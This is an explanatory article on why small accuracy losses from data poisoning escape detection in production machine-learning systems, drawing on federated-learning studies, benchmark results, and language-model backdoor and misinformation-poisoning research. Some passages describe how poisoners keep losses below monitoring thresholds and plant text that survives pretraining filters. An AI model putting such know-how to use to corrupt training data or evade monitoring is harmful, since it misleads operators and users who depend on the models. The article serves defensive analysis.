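# Why small accuracy losses from poisoning are hard to detect in production machine-learning systems

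## What poisoning is and the claim that small losses go unnoticed

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data or training updates from which a machine-learning model learns. Some attackers want the model to fail on a few chosen inputs, while others want to make it less accurate overall. If overall accuracy falls by only a few percentage points, the organization that runs the model may never find out, because nobody knows how accurate the model would have been without the poisoning.

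The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated detection signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, language-processing models, malware detectors and models of medical and financial records.

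### Training, testing and retraining

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. In supervised learning, every example has a label that gives the correct answer. For an image of a handwritten character, the label is the character the writer meant. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its answers match the labels as well as the method allows. Developers keep some labelled examples out of training and test the model on these held-out examples afterwards. The model's accuracy is the share it gets right, so a model that reads 850 of 1,000 held-out characters correctly has an accuracy of 85%.

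A fall in accuracy from 85% to 82% is a loss of only three percentage points, but it increases errors by a fifth, from 15 to 18 in every hundred predictions.

After testing, the developer deploys the model to handle new inputs from real users. These inputs have no labels, so the operator can see every answer the model gives but learns whether an answer was right only if somebody checks it or the truth comes out later. Many operators also retrain their models on fresh data because spammers change their wording and customers change their habits. Corrupted examples can enter the training data each time.

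Outsiders' data can enter at several of these points. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published jointly with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand covers third-party datasets, material collected from the web, and user feedback. The agencies estimate that controlling enough of some large web datasets to tamper with them would cost roughly $1,000, and $60 for one of them. They advise operators to verify and validate a model again each time new data or user feedback goes into it.

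The real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe all depended on continuous updating. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that kept learning from its conversations, and took it down within a day because users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware classification service, to make it misclassify that family. Because people noticed all of these incidents, they don't show how often small losses go undetected.

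### Untargeted and targeted poisoning

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on inputs in general. A poisoned character recogniser, for example, misreads more characters of every kind, from every writer. It is also called indiscriminate, availability or Byzantine poisoning. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for participants that fail or send false information in arbitrary ways. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only on chosen inputs, for example by making a traffic monitor count trucks as cars. A backdoor is a form of targeted poisoning that a hidden trigger sets off, as when an image classifier mislabels any picture that contains a certain small patch.

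Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect targeted poisoning, because getting every example of one class wrong lowers accuracy by at most that class's share of the test cases. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a model to recognise vehicles by their sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. After he changed the labels of 48 truck recordings, the model mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could not have lowered accuracy by more than 2.7 points. The measured figures are rough, since they come from three training runs and a small number of trucks, but the limit holds for any model.

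*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar case in language models, where harmless-looking training text planted social biases. In one test, the share of answers that a grading model judged biased rose by 61.6 percentage points. Scores on three benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with known correct answers) covering general reasoning, mathematics and programming typically moved by no more than 0.1 points.

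Untargeted poisoning should be easier to catch because it lowers accuracy. The argument that it can still go unnoticed comes from work on federated learning.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with many users or organisations. A phone keyboard, for instance, can learn to predict the next word from what millions of people type without their messages leaving their phones. In each round of training, a central server sends the current model to a selection of participants, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between the parameters it received and the parameters it ended with. The server combines the updates using a formula called the aggregation rule and applies the result to the shared model. The simplest aggregation rule is an average.

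This arrangement protects privacy, but it also makes every client an outsider whose data the server cannot inspect. A poisoner can corrupt the data on some clients, which then compute their updates correctly from bad examples, or can break into the devices and alter the updates directly. Most federated learning platforms come without protection against either attack. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine industry platforms, including those of Google, Microsoft and Huawei. All nine offer plain averaging, and seven come with no stated security guarantee.

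### The claim and its example

*Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, makes the best-known version of the claim that small losses go unnoticed. It appeared as a preprint in 2021 and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. The researchers worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and at Google, which uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard.

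Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a service that reads handwritten characters. Without poisoning, federated learning would give the service a model with 85% accuracy. Poisoned updates keep its accuracy between 78% and 82%, depending on how many clients the poisoner controls. The provider sees 80%, for instance, and assumes this is the highest accuracy achievable on the task. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this mistake to "the absence of reliable benchmarks for the target application". They also suggest that a dishonest competitor might gain from the poisoning, because its own service would look a few points better. The loss would affect most users and all kinds of input, so no single group of complaints would reveal it.

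The 85% figure comes from a benchmark for handwritten characters, reported in *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020). A provider has no such benchmark for its own application. Real federated datasets are proprietary, which is why Shejwalkar and colleagues say they had to use public ones, so a provider cannot look up what others have achieved on its users' data. It may not have a good test set of its own either. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* notes that validation data are often inaccessible in federated learning, and Reddi, Charles and colleagues tuned their methods using the error on the training data instead.

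The provider's position is even worse because a model can fall short of 85% without being poisoned. Reddi and colleagues compared five ways of combining updates on handwritten characters, with no poisoning, and got accuracies from 84.9% to 85.6%. Shejwalkar and colleagues also used handwritten characters, with a small network called LeNet and 34,000 simulated clients, and their unpoisoned model reached only about 82.4%. (Elsewhere in the paper the figure is 82.3% or 83.4%.) An accuracy of 82% would therefore be about three points low by the first group's results but nearly normal by the second's. The choice of method mattered far more on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where Reddi and colleagues got 72.8% with plain averaging and 78.0% with the best alternative. An honest provider using an ordinary method can therefore get an accuracy five points lower than a better method would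 have given, which is about as large as the loss from poisoning in the example.

These points don't prove that operators miss small losses in accuracy. The claim rests on an argument about what a provider can know, and the experiments in *Back to the Drawing Board* measure how far accuracy falls without testing whether someone monitoring a live service would notice.

### Why researchers can compute the loss and operators cannot

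The same paper contains the formula by which its authors measure damage:

attack impact = accuracy without the attack − accuracy under the attack

The attack impact is how much the attack lowers the shared model's peak accuracy, which is the highest accuracy it reaches in any round of training. If a model peaks at 85% without the attack and at 80% under it, the attack impact is five percentage points.

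Researchers can measure both terms because they train twice. They hold all the data and choose which clients are malicious, so they can repeat the training without the attack. An operator has trained once, on whatever came in, and can measure only the second term. The operator can't remove the poisoned updates and retrain without knowing which updates were poisoned, or whether any were.

An operator cannot tell how much accuracy a model has lost to poisoning without knowing its unpoisoned accuracy, which is the accuracy the same training procedure would have reached on uncorrupted data. A model at 80% has lost nothing if its unpoisoned accuracy is also 80%, five points if it is 85%, and ten if it is 90%. Labeling a million extra test cases could establish that the model's accuracy is 80.0% and not 80.1%, but the operator would still not know the unpoisoned accuracy.

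The provider in the example also confuses the unpoisoned accuracy with the best possible accuracy, which is the highest that any model could reach given the information in the inputs. The best possible accuracy is below 100% because some handwriting is illegible to everybody, and a given training procedure will usually produce a model that is less accurate still. Evidence that a task is hard therefore does not show that a model is as accurate as it could be.

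### Large losses and small ones

NIST's taxonomy seems at first to contradict this. Vassilev and colleagues write that untargeted poisoning, which they call availability poisoning, is "usually detectable by monitoring the standard performance metrics of ML models". They mean accuracy and related measures such as precision (the share of the model's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). They say this is because these attacks cause a large degradation in performance.

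That reason also limits the statement to attacks that aim to make a model useless. In the spam-filter attack of 2008, the poisoned filter threw out so much legitimate mail that it was hardly worth running. Nobody needs to know the exact unpoisoned accuracy to see that something is wrong with a filter like that, or with a character recogniser that gets 40% right. Shejwalkar and colleagues would agree, since their warning concerns reductions of "only a few percentage points". The taxonomy's reasoning does not apply to losses that small. Neither source specifies how big a loss must be to count as large.

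Detection depends on when the poison arrives as well as on how much accuracy is lost. Monitoring compares a model with an earlier state, so it has a fair chance of catching the loss when a sound model is already in service and the poison arrives with a later retraining. The operator then has a record of 85% accuracy and can see that the new version reaches 81%. If the poison was there from the first round of training, the record starts at 81% and shows no fall. The provider in the example is in this second position, which is most likely to arise with a new service that has no predecessor.

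How serious this concern is depends on how often poisoning causes losses of this size. *Back to the Drawing Board* also reports that simple defences keep the losses very small when few clients are malicious.

An operator who suspects a small loss needs to find out whether accuracy has dropped at all, which requires another accuracy figure to compare with the model's own. The operator also needs to find out how large the loss is. On 1,000 held-out cases, a three-point drop means thirty fewer correct answers, and chance in the choice of cases can easily change the number of correct answers by ten or twenty.

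Someone who notices a drop in accuracy must still determine whether poisoning caused it, because faulty devices and drift also lower accuracy. Drift is the change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the correct answers to them. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that, for purposes of detection, deliberately corrupted updates are no different from updates produced by a system failure. According to CPO Magazine, the security agencies' joint guidance distinguishes drift from poisoning by pace, with drift causing a slow and gradual decline and poisoning causing a sharp spike of problems. That distinction may work for a crude attack, but an attacker who wanted to lower accuracy by only a few percentage points, and spread the loss over many retrainings, would also cause a slow and gradual decline.

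## How much accuracy poisoning costs at realistic scale

How small a loss monitoring should be able to detect depends on how much accuracy a model loses when a poisoner controls a plausible share of its training data. Most of the evidence comes from the experiments in *Back to the Drawing Board* in which the server had no defence and averaged the updates it received.

### How many clients a poisoner can control

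Earlier research on untargeted poisoning in federated learning usually gave the poisoner between 20% and 50% of the clients, enough to cause obvious damage. *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023) reports that even with one client in ten compromised, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 85.8% to 6.3% on handwritten characters. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it fell from 85.4% to 10.0%, the same as guessing at random among the ten classes.

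Shejwalkar and colleagues object that such attacks are impractical. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. They set the practical limit at 0.1% of clients, or a million Gboard phones, for an attacker who corrupts only data. The limit is 0.01%, or 100,000 phones, for an attacker who alters updates, because that attacker has to break into each device and keep control of it.

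Even the lower limit of 100,000 phones would cost about $2.5 million, at the $25 or so per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. The poisoner would also have to evade anti-malware checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone who controlled that many phones could instead steal logins or commit advertising fraud.

These limits are informed estimates that Shejwalkar and colleagues drew from surveys and discussions among specialists. They assume that the service can keep out fake accounts. A percentage that is impractical to reach in Gboard may be easy to reach in a small service. With 34,000 clients, 0.1% is 34 clients and 0.01% is three or four, so a few people with a few dozen old phones could exceed both limits.

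### Losses without a defence

The experiments used three public datasets:

- **Handwritten characters (FEMNIST):** about 670,000 images of letters and digits in 62 classes. Shejwalkar and colleagues split the work of 3,400 writers among 34,000 simulated clients, and the server picked 50 of them in each of 500 rounds.
- **CIFAR-10:** 50,000 training photographs divided among 1,000 clients, with 25 picked in each of 1,000 rounds.
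- **Purchase:** about 187,000 training records of shoppers' purchases in 100 classes, divided among 5,000 clients, with 25 picked in each of 500 rounds.

The introduction to the paper gives these accuracies at the practical limits, with the loss in percentage points in brackets:

| Dataset | No poisoning | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Corrupted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% (2.0) | 73.4% (10.0) |
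| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% (1.5) | 82.9% (3.7) |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% (0.1) | 76.4% (9.0) |

Corrupted data lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, and the drop on the Purchase dataset was equivalent to five more errors on 5,000 test records. Corrupted updates lowered accuracy much more, even though the poisoner controlled only a tenth as many clients.

The results section of the same paper gives different losses for handwritten characters. Corrupted data lowered accuracy by about five points and corrupted updates by about two, from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. The two passages therefore differ on which attack is worse and on how much damage each does. Shejwalkar and colleagues kept both sets of figures after the preprint, in the version for the 2022 symposium, and Shejwalkar repeats the two- and five-point figures in the dissertation a year later.

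### The starting accuracy is uncertain too

Any error in the unpoisoned accuracy causes an equal error in the estimated accuracy loss from poisoning. For handwritten characters, there are at least five possible values for the unpoisoned accuracy. The table shows the estimated loss for each value if the poisoned model's accuracy is 81.4%.

| Unpoisoned accuracy | Origin of the figure | Apparent loss (points) |
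|---|---|---|
| 82.3% | Results section of *Back to the Drawing Board* | 0.9 |
| 82.4% | Its description of the experiments | 1.0 |
| 83.4% | Its introduction | 2.0 |
| 85% | *Adaptive Federated Optimization* | 3.6 |
| 85.8% | Shejwalkar, with 3,400 clients | 4.4 |

Only the first three figures describe the same experiment. They differ by 1.1 points, which is more than the accuracy lost to poisoning when measured against the lowest of them. The last two come from other training set-ups, but the table includes them because an operator looking for a published figure might well pick one. The 85.8% model used the same type of network and the same dataset, but had a tenth as many clients, each with far more data. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that accuracy rises when clients have more data, which probably explains much of the gap.

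The problem is worse for Purchase, whose unpoisoned accuracy is given as 85.4% in the introduction and 81.2% in the description of the experiments. If the lower figure is the baseline, corrupted updates reduced accuracy by 4.8 points instead of 9.0, and corrupted data seem to have raised it by 4.1 points.

Of the three datasets, only CIFAR-10 has the same unpoisoned accuracy throughout the paper, so its accuracy losses of 1.5 and 3.7 points are the most reliable.

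### What produces the small losses

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses to the server picking so few clients in each round that most rounds include no compromised client. For handwritten characters, with 50 clients per round and 0.1% of all clients compromised, a compromised client takes part in about one round in twenty, and the honest clients can undo the damage in the other nineteen.

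At 0.01%, a compromised client takes part in only one round in 200, or two or three times during training. (In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the share must be some kind of rate, not a head count.) But plain averaging sets no limit on the size of an update, and Shejwalkar and colleagues write that a single altered update can completely corrupt the model and prevent any further learning.

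This affects how to read the losses, because attack impact is calculated from peak accuracy. Suppose the first altered update arrives in round 200 and ruins the model. The peak is then the best accuracy the model reached by round 199, perhaps only a few points below normal. An operator who deployed the final model would see its accuracy collapse, while one who had kept the best earlier version would have a model with only a small loss. Both would know that something had gone wrong, unlike the provider who sees 80% and suspects nothing.

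The measured losses may not have arisen this way. Shejwalkar and colleagues also write that the final model converges with high accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with an update that stops all learning. But if the timing of two or three events decides the outcome, repeated runs of the same experiment could give very different losses, which may explain part of the gap between two points and ten.

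The published accuracy losses from corrupted data are probably too high. In the handwriting experiment, each compromised client held 20,000 corrupted examples, while an honest client held about 20. Thirty-four compromised clients would together hold 680,000, slightly more than the entire honest dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times an honest client's data the practical maximum, because phones and watches can process only a limited amount in each round. They report that losses within that limit are negligible even with 10% of clients compromised.

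Their wording is also inconsistent here. They call the effect on handwritten characters negligible at a thousand times an honest client's data, with up to 1% of clients compromised, but with the same amount of data they had measured a loss of two or five points when only 0.1% were compromised. In the results, they also describe a five-point fall as "just" 5%, although they argue that untargeted poisoning should be taken seriously because losses of three to seven points are significant for a commercial service.

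Some of the data attacks rely on a stand-in for the shared model, and these did less damage when the poisoner had to guess the shared model's design.

### Federations of organisations

Federated learning among banks or hospitals involves at most about a hundred clients, and all of them take part in every round, so the server's sampling gives no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues still found that corrupted data had no impact, even with plain averaging. The poisoners in their experiment were individual customers or patients whose records reached an organisation's training data, and honest records outnumbered theirs. The result held whether the poisoners were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few.

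They did not test altered updates in this setting because a poisoner would have to break into a bank and stay there, or persuade an organisation to breach its contract, and they judged both too unlikely to study. The finding therefore covers poisoning by dishonest customers but not by dishonest members.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, also has every client take part in every round, but it gives the poisoner more power. It compared 15 attacks and 17 defences on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, in 2,040 combinations. Full participation suits a comparison of attacks, but it means a compromised client never has to wait for the server to pick it, so the resulting accuracy losses do not carry over to a service that samples a few dozen phones from many thousands.

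The most damaging attacks on handwritten digits were different from those on CIFAR-10, so an operator cannot assume that the worst loss on one task is also the worst on another. Zhang and colleagues also write that attacks imitating the statistics of honest updates are harder to detect but do less damage. This is one reason to expect poisoning that gets past a server's checks to usually reduce accuracy only slightly.

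### Models trained in one place

Most models learn from data that one organisation has already collected. For these models, the relevant figure is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and the resulting accuracy loss varies enormously between datasets.

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) measures how much accuracy poisoning removes from logistic regression, a simple and widely used method that weighs the features of an input to choose between two answers. With a poisoning budget of 5%, mean accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a dataset of biopsies, 13.2 points on banknotes and 26.0 points on spam emails. Most of the loss on spam had occurred by 5%, while the loss on banknotes kept growing with the budget and reached 29 points.

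On the fourth dataset, which covers stock-market movements, poisoning lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.2 points. This small loss doesn't show that the model was robust, because its accuracy without poisoning was only 51.2%, hardly better than a coin toss, and had little room to fall. A small loss can therefore mean either that the poison did little or that the model was poor to begin with.

In the same experiments, the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that takes into account both kinds of right answer and both kinds of error, fell further than accuracy did and showed effects that accuracy did not. Operators can easily record it alongside accuracy. These losses are high partly because the poisoner can use the clean training data to work out what will do the most harm, and can combine features in ways that never occur in real examples.

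Losses are smaller on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists March 2026 figures for four attacks in its table *Data Poisoning on MNIST (test)*. Three of the attacks use optimisation to find the most damaging examples, while the fourth, label flipping, just gives training examples wrong labels.

| Attack | Loss for a small neural network (98.02% unpoisoned) | Loss for logistic regression (92.34% unpoisoned) |
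|---|---|---|
| KFAC | 3.99 | 5.40 |
| BOME | 1.63 | 2.22 |
| TGDA | 1.48 | 2.78 |
| Label flipping | 0.05 | 1.52 |

The figures appear to come from *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), which matches the table in its methods, models and date. The paper is mainly about a faster way to solve nested optimisation problems, in which one choice depends on the outcome of another. Poisoning is such a problem because the effect of a corrupted example depends on the model that training produces.

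Label flipping lowered the neural network's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, or five of MNIST's 10,000 test images, which no operator would notice. The optimised attacks lowered it by between 1.5 and 4 points. Most of that range comes from the quality of the optimisation, as the best method reduced accuracy by more than twice as much as either of the other two. A published accuracy loss is therefore only what the best attack at the time achieved, and later attacks may do more damage with the same access.

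A four-point loss of accuracy also increases errors by a much larger proportion in an accurate model than in a mediocre one. The strongest attack would raise the network's error rate from 1.98% to 5.97%, roughly tripling its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the federated model's loss of 1.5 points increased its errors by only about a ninth. Operators of very accurate models can see such losses more easily in the error rate than in the accuracy figure.

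Even when Dahme quadrupled the number of changed truck labels to 192, overall accuracy fell only to 86.4%, a drop he could not distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

### How small a loss to look for

Monitoring that can detect only losses of five points or more would catch the attacks on spam and banknote classifiers. It would miss the two losses on CIFAR-10 and every loss in the table for the small neural network. A reasonable target is to detect losses of about 1.5 points, which would cover the dependable federated results and nearly all of the optimised attacks on digit classifiers. Losses below one point do occur, but the effort needed to detect them rises quickly as they get smaller, and the damage to users is usually slight.

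A poisoner who knew the target could try to stay below it. Nearly all the experiments above were designed to cause as much damage as possible, but damage generally grows with the number of corrupted examples or clients, so someone who can cause a large loss can usually cause a smaller one. Since 2023, researchers have also published attacks that aim for a chosen accuracy instead of the lowest possible. A cautious poisoner may therefore cause smaller losses than the experiments measured.

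### Language models

Large language models learn from text that developers collect from the web, where anyone can publish. In the best-known result on poisoning these models, Souly, Rando and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor, regardless of the size of the model or its training data. This seems to imply that a tiny amount of bad text can damage any model.

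That result concerns what a model does when the hidden trigger appears, and does not show that 250 documents make a model less accurate on ordinary questions. Researchers measure the two effects separately. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, uses accuracy on clean test cases for label flipping and adds a separate success rate for backdoors. Little of the other training data contains a rare trigger, so a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough to teach the model to respond to it. Answers to ordinary questions depend on vast amounts of unpoisoned text, and there is no reason to expect a fixed number of documents to outweigh all of it.

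Planted text must also survive the developer's processing before a model can learn from it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of it does. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting through three stages, which they measured for comments on web pages:

1. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments.
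2. When software extracted the text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived.
3. Filters for form, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages.

The product is 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues point out that this would affect more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a large open training set in which Wikipedia's share is 0.067%. They inserted the comments into archived copies of pages, not real websites, and ran those copies through the tools that produced Dolma 3, so other developers' filters may give different results.

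The 0.13% figure is a high estimate of what one campaign could achieve, because it assumes that the poisoner can post on every page that has comments. Only about 23% of such pages accept comments from people without an account, according to the paper's breakdown. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to roughly 0.03%, if their text survives as often as text from the rest. That could still be far more than 250 documents in a large training set, which is why the finding matters for backdoors.

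Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% without poisoning. After further training to follow instructions, the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to less than three. The experiments measured bias on this one narrow topic and did not test whether the models became worse at anything else.

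The form of poisoned text also affects whether it reaches the model, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of planted text and found that false claims in fluent English survived in 65.3% of documents, compared with 1.2% for strings of random characters.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that The Register reported on in January 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted material to the crawlers that collect training data for AI companies. No one appears to have published a measurement of lost general accuracy from this or any similar campaign. That is only weak evidence that the campaign has failed, because measuring its effect would require training the same large model again without the planted material. Only the developer could do that, and it would first have to identify which documents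 to leave out.

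## Choosing what to compare the deployed model with

An operator looking for an accuracy loss of 1.5 points can compare the deployed model with its own past performance if the model was sound when it entered service. If the model's first training included poisoned data, the operator needs a different reference.

Practitioners describe this as an unsolved problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. One participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Others wanted "deviation thresholds", which would trigger a review once a model had moved too far from its baseline. Participants also complained of a lack of good ground-truth data, meaning test cases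 with known correct answers. Without these, an operator cannot measure the deployed model or the reference.

The quotations are anonymous and come from notes, and most of the discussion concerned generative AI. Rao and colleagues did not recommend a threshold or count how many organisations lack a baseline. Their report is good evidence that practitioners know about the gap, but it doesn't show how common the gap is.

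### The previous release

The cheapest reference is usually the previous release of the same model, because the operator has already paid for it and only has to keep a copy and run it on the same labelled cases as the new release. An old test score is a poor substitute for rerunning the old model, because the earlier inputs may have been easier.

Comparing the deployed model with the previous release can reveal the effect of poison that arrived between the two. If the same source poisoned both, the comparison may show no difference. An unrelated improvement can also hide a loss, as when a better training method adds three points of accuracy and new poison removes them. When a loss builds up over many releases, each comparison shows only the loss since the previous release.

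Retraining also changes scores for reasons unrelated to poison, often by as much as the small losses that poisoning causes. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open language models, training each one further on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to work a chosen item, such as a particular year, into the poems and stories they wrote. With the most effective version of the poison, 11 of the 12 models did so more than 70% of the time.

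Sun and colleagues then compared the poisoned models with the same models before fine-tuning, on three public benchmarks. Scores moved by 1.0 point on average. The largest fall was 2.4 points and the largest rise 3.4, and nearly half of the 36 scores went up. (The paper's conclusion puts the largest drop at one point, which does not match its own table.)

Ten poisoned poems are very unlikely to have made a model 3.4 points better at science questions, so the rise probably came from the other 1,000 examples or from chance. The fall of 2.4 points may also have come from those examples or from chance. It occurred on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. The model scored 80.0% before fine-tuning, 77.6% after fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added parameters, and 80.2% after fine-tuning of all its parameters. Both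 kinds of fine-tuning used the same sort of poison.

Fine-tuning the same models on the 1,000 ordinary examples alone would have separated the effect of the poison from the effect of the training. Sun and colleagues define a successful attack by comparison with a model trained on clean data, but their benchmark tables use the model before fine-tuning instead. The missing comparison would have taken little computing time, since each run of the less demanding kind of fine-tuning took about half an hour on one processor.

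### Public benchmarks

A public benchmark costs little to run, can be used for a service that has no earlier version, and has published scores that show what other models have achieved. But it can reveal a loss only on the kinds of cases it contains, and several studies of medical language models show that this leaves out a lot.

The best-known study is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they started with The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which accounted for about 4.5% of the documents. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with convincing medical misinformation written by GPT-3.5, then trained models on the altered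 collections. In later versions, they reduced the share until misinformation made up 0.001% of all the training data.

Even this tiny share can be a lot of text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model trained on two trillion tokens, 0.001% is 20 million tokens. The researchers estimated that this would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for under $100.

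The researchers measured harm as false or dangerous medical content in the models' answers. According to TechSpot, more than 7% of answers at the 0.001% level contained incorrect information. Carew, in a summary for clinicians, instead reports that inaccurate responses became about 5% more likely. Carew's figure is more useful because some of the wrong answers would have occurred without any poison. Its P value is 0.038, so if the poison had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about once in 26 experiments. The evidence of harm at the lowest dose is therefore fairly weak. At the higher doses, the models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers had not poisoned.

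The poisoned models nevertheless scored about as well as unpoisoned control models on all five medical benchmarks in the study. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place, reports the same result and calls it unexpected. (It identifies the attacked models as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which does not fit the design TechSpot describes.) Benchmark scores did not separate the two groups even though the researchers had control models, which an operator normally lacks.

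Whether researchers say two models score the same depends on how large a difference they are willing to ignore. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o for three medical tasks, once with clean examples and once with poisoned ones. In the vaccination task, poisoning cut the share of patients for whom the model recommended a vaccine from 99.5% to 20.4%. The table gives the poisoned model's benchmark score minus the clean model's, in percentage points.

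| Task in fine-tuning | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination advice | −3.1 | −3.7 | −2.0 |
| Drug recommendations | −0.6 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Diagnostic tests | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.7 |

Yang and colleagues call these scores "of the same level", but an operator trying to detect a 1.5-point loss would not treat them as equal. The most convincing loss is the 3.7 points on MedMCQA, where the three clean models scored between 72.4% and 73.6% and the poisoned vaccination model scored 69.9%. The 6.5-point loss on PubMedQA is larger but less convincing, because the clean models themselves differed by 6.1 points and the poisoned model scored only slightly below the worst of them.

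All of this poisoning was targeted, so these results do not show that benchmarks miss a general loss of accuracy. Untargeted poisoning should lower the score on any benchmark that resembles the application. In the medical results and *PoisonForge*, the benchmarks missed the damage because it fell on cases they barely covered. A benchmark can also miss a general loss if its questions have little in common with the application's inputs.

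*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many published scores lack the margin of error an operator would need to interpret a gap of one or two points.

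Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether scores on four common-sense benchmarks predicted how well 23 models did on eight other tasks that call for common sense. After allowing for model size and general ability, the scores consistently improved predictions for only a few of the tasks. They helped to predict how well a model followed stories about people with false beliefs, but were of little use for sarcasm. Some of the tasks had very few test cases (one had 31), which probably explains part of why the benchmarks predicted so poorly. The study also compares different models, whereas an operator is worried about a decline in one model. Still, if a model can do well on the benchmark and poorly on a related task, its accuracy on the task could presumably fall without much change in the benchmark score.

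The provider in the handwriting example could make a further mistake by comparing its 80% accuracy on users' handwriting with the published 85%. Its users may write less legibly than the people whose writing is in the benchmark. Testing its own model on the benchmark's images would remove that difference, but the comparison would still be uneven because only the published model was trained on images from the same collection.

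### Rival products, people and fixed rules

Testing a rival's product requires paying usage fees and having a set of labelled cases from the operator's own application. If the provider believes 80% is the best achievable accuracy and a rival reads 85% of the same characters correctly, the test shows that the provider's belief is wrong.

An accuracy gap between a provider's model and a rival's can have causes other than poisoning. Differences in training method alone accounted for five points on CIFAR-10, and the rival may also have more data. A provider that is five points behind will probably conclude that it needs better engineers, even if a competitor has poisoned its model. If both companies collected training data from the same poisoned websites, the gap may disappear.

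An operator short of labelled cases would take a risk by treating a rival model's answers as correct, because the two models may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

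Suppose the deployed model and its rival each get ten of every hundred cases wrong, and give the same wrong answer on six. Scoring the deployed model against the rival's answers would count those six errors as correct, but would also count the deployed model's correct answers as errors wherever the rival was wrong. Kim and colleagues found that the net effect was to inflate the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the answers. A poisoned model that had become less accurate than its rival would therefore look more accurate than it was.

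An advantage of comparing the model with people is that a poisoner cannot lower human accuracy by corrupting training data. If people can read 97% of the characters and the model reads 80%, illegible handwriting does not explain most of the model's errors. But human accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate the model would be without poisoning. If the unpoisoned model would read 85%, it would be 12 points behind people and the poisoned model 17 points behind, and nobody could tell from the gap alone which one was deployed.

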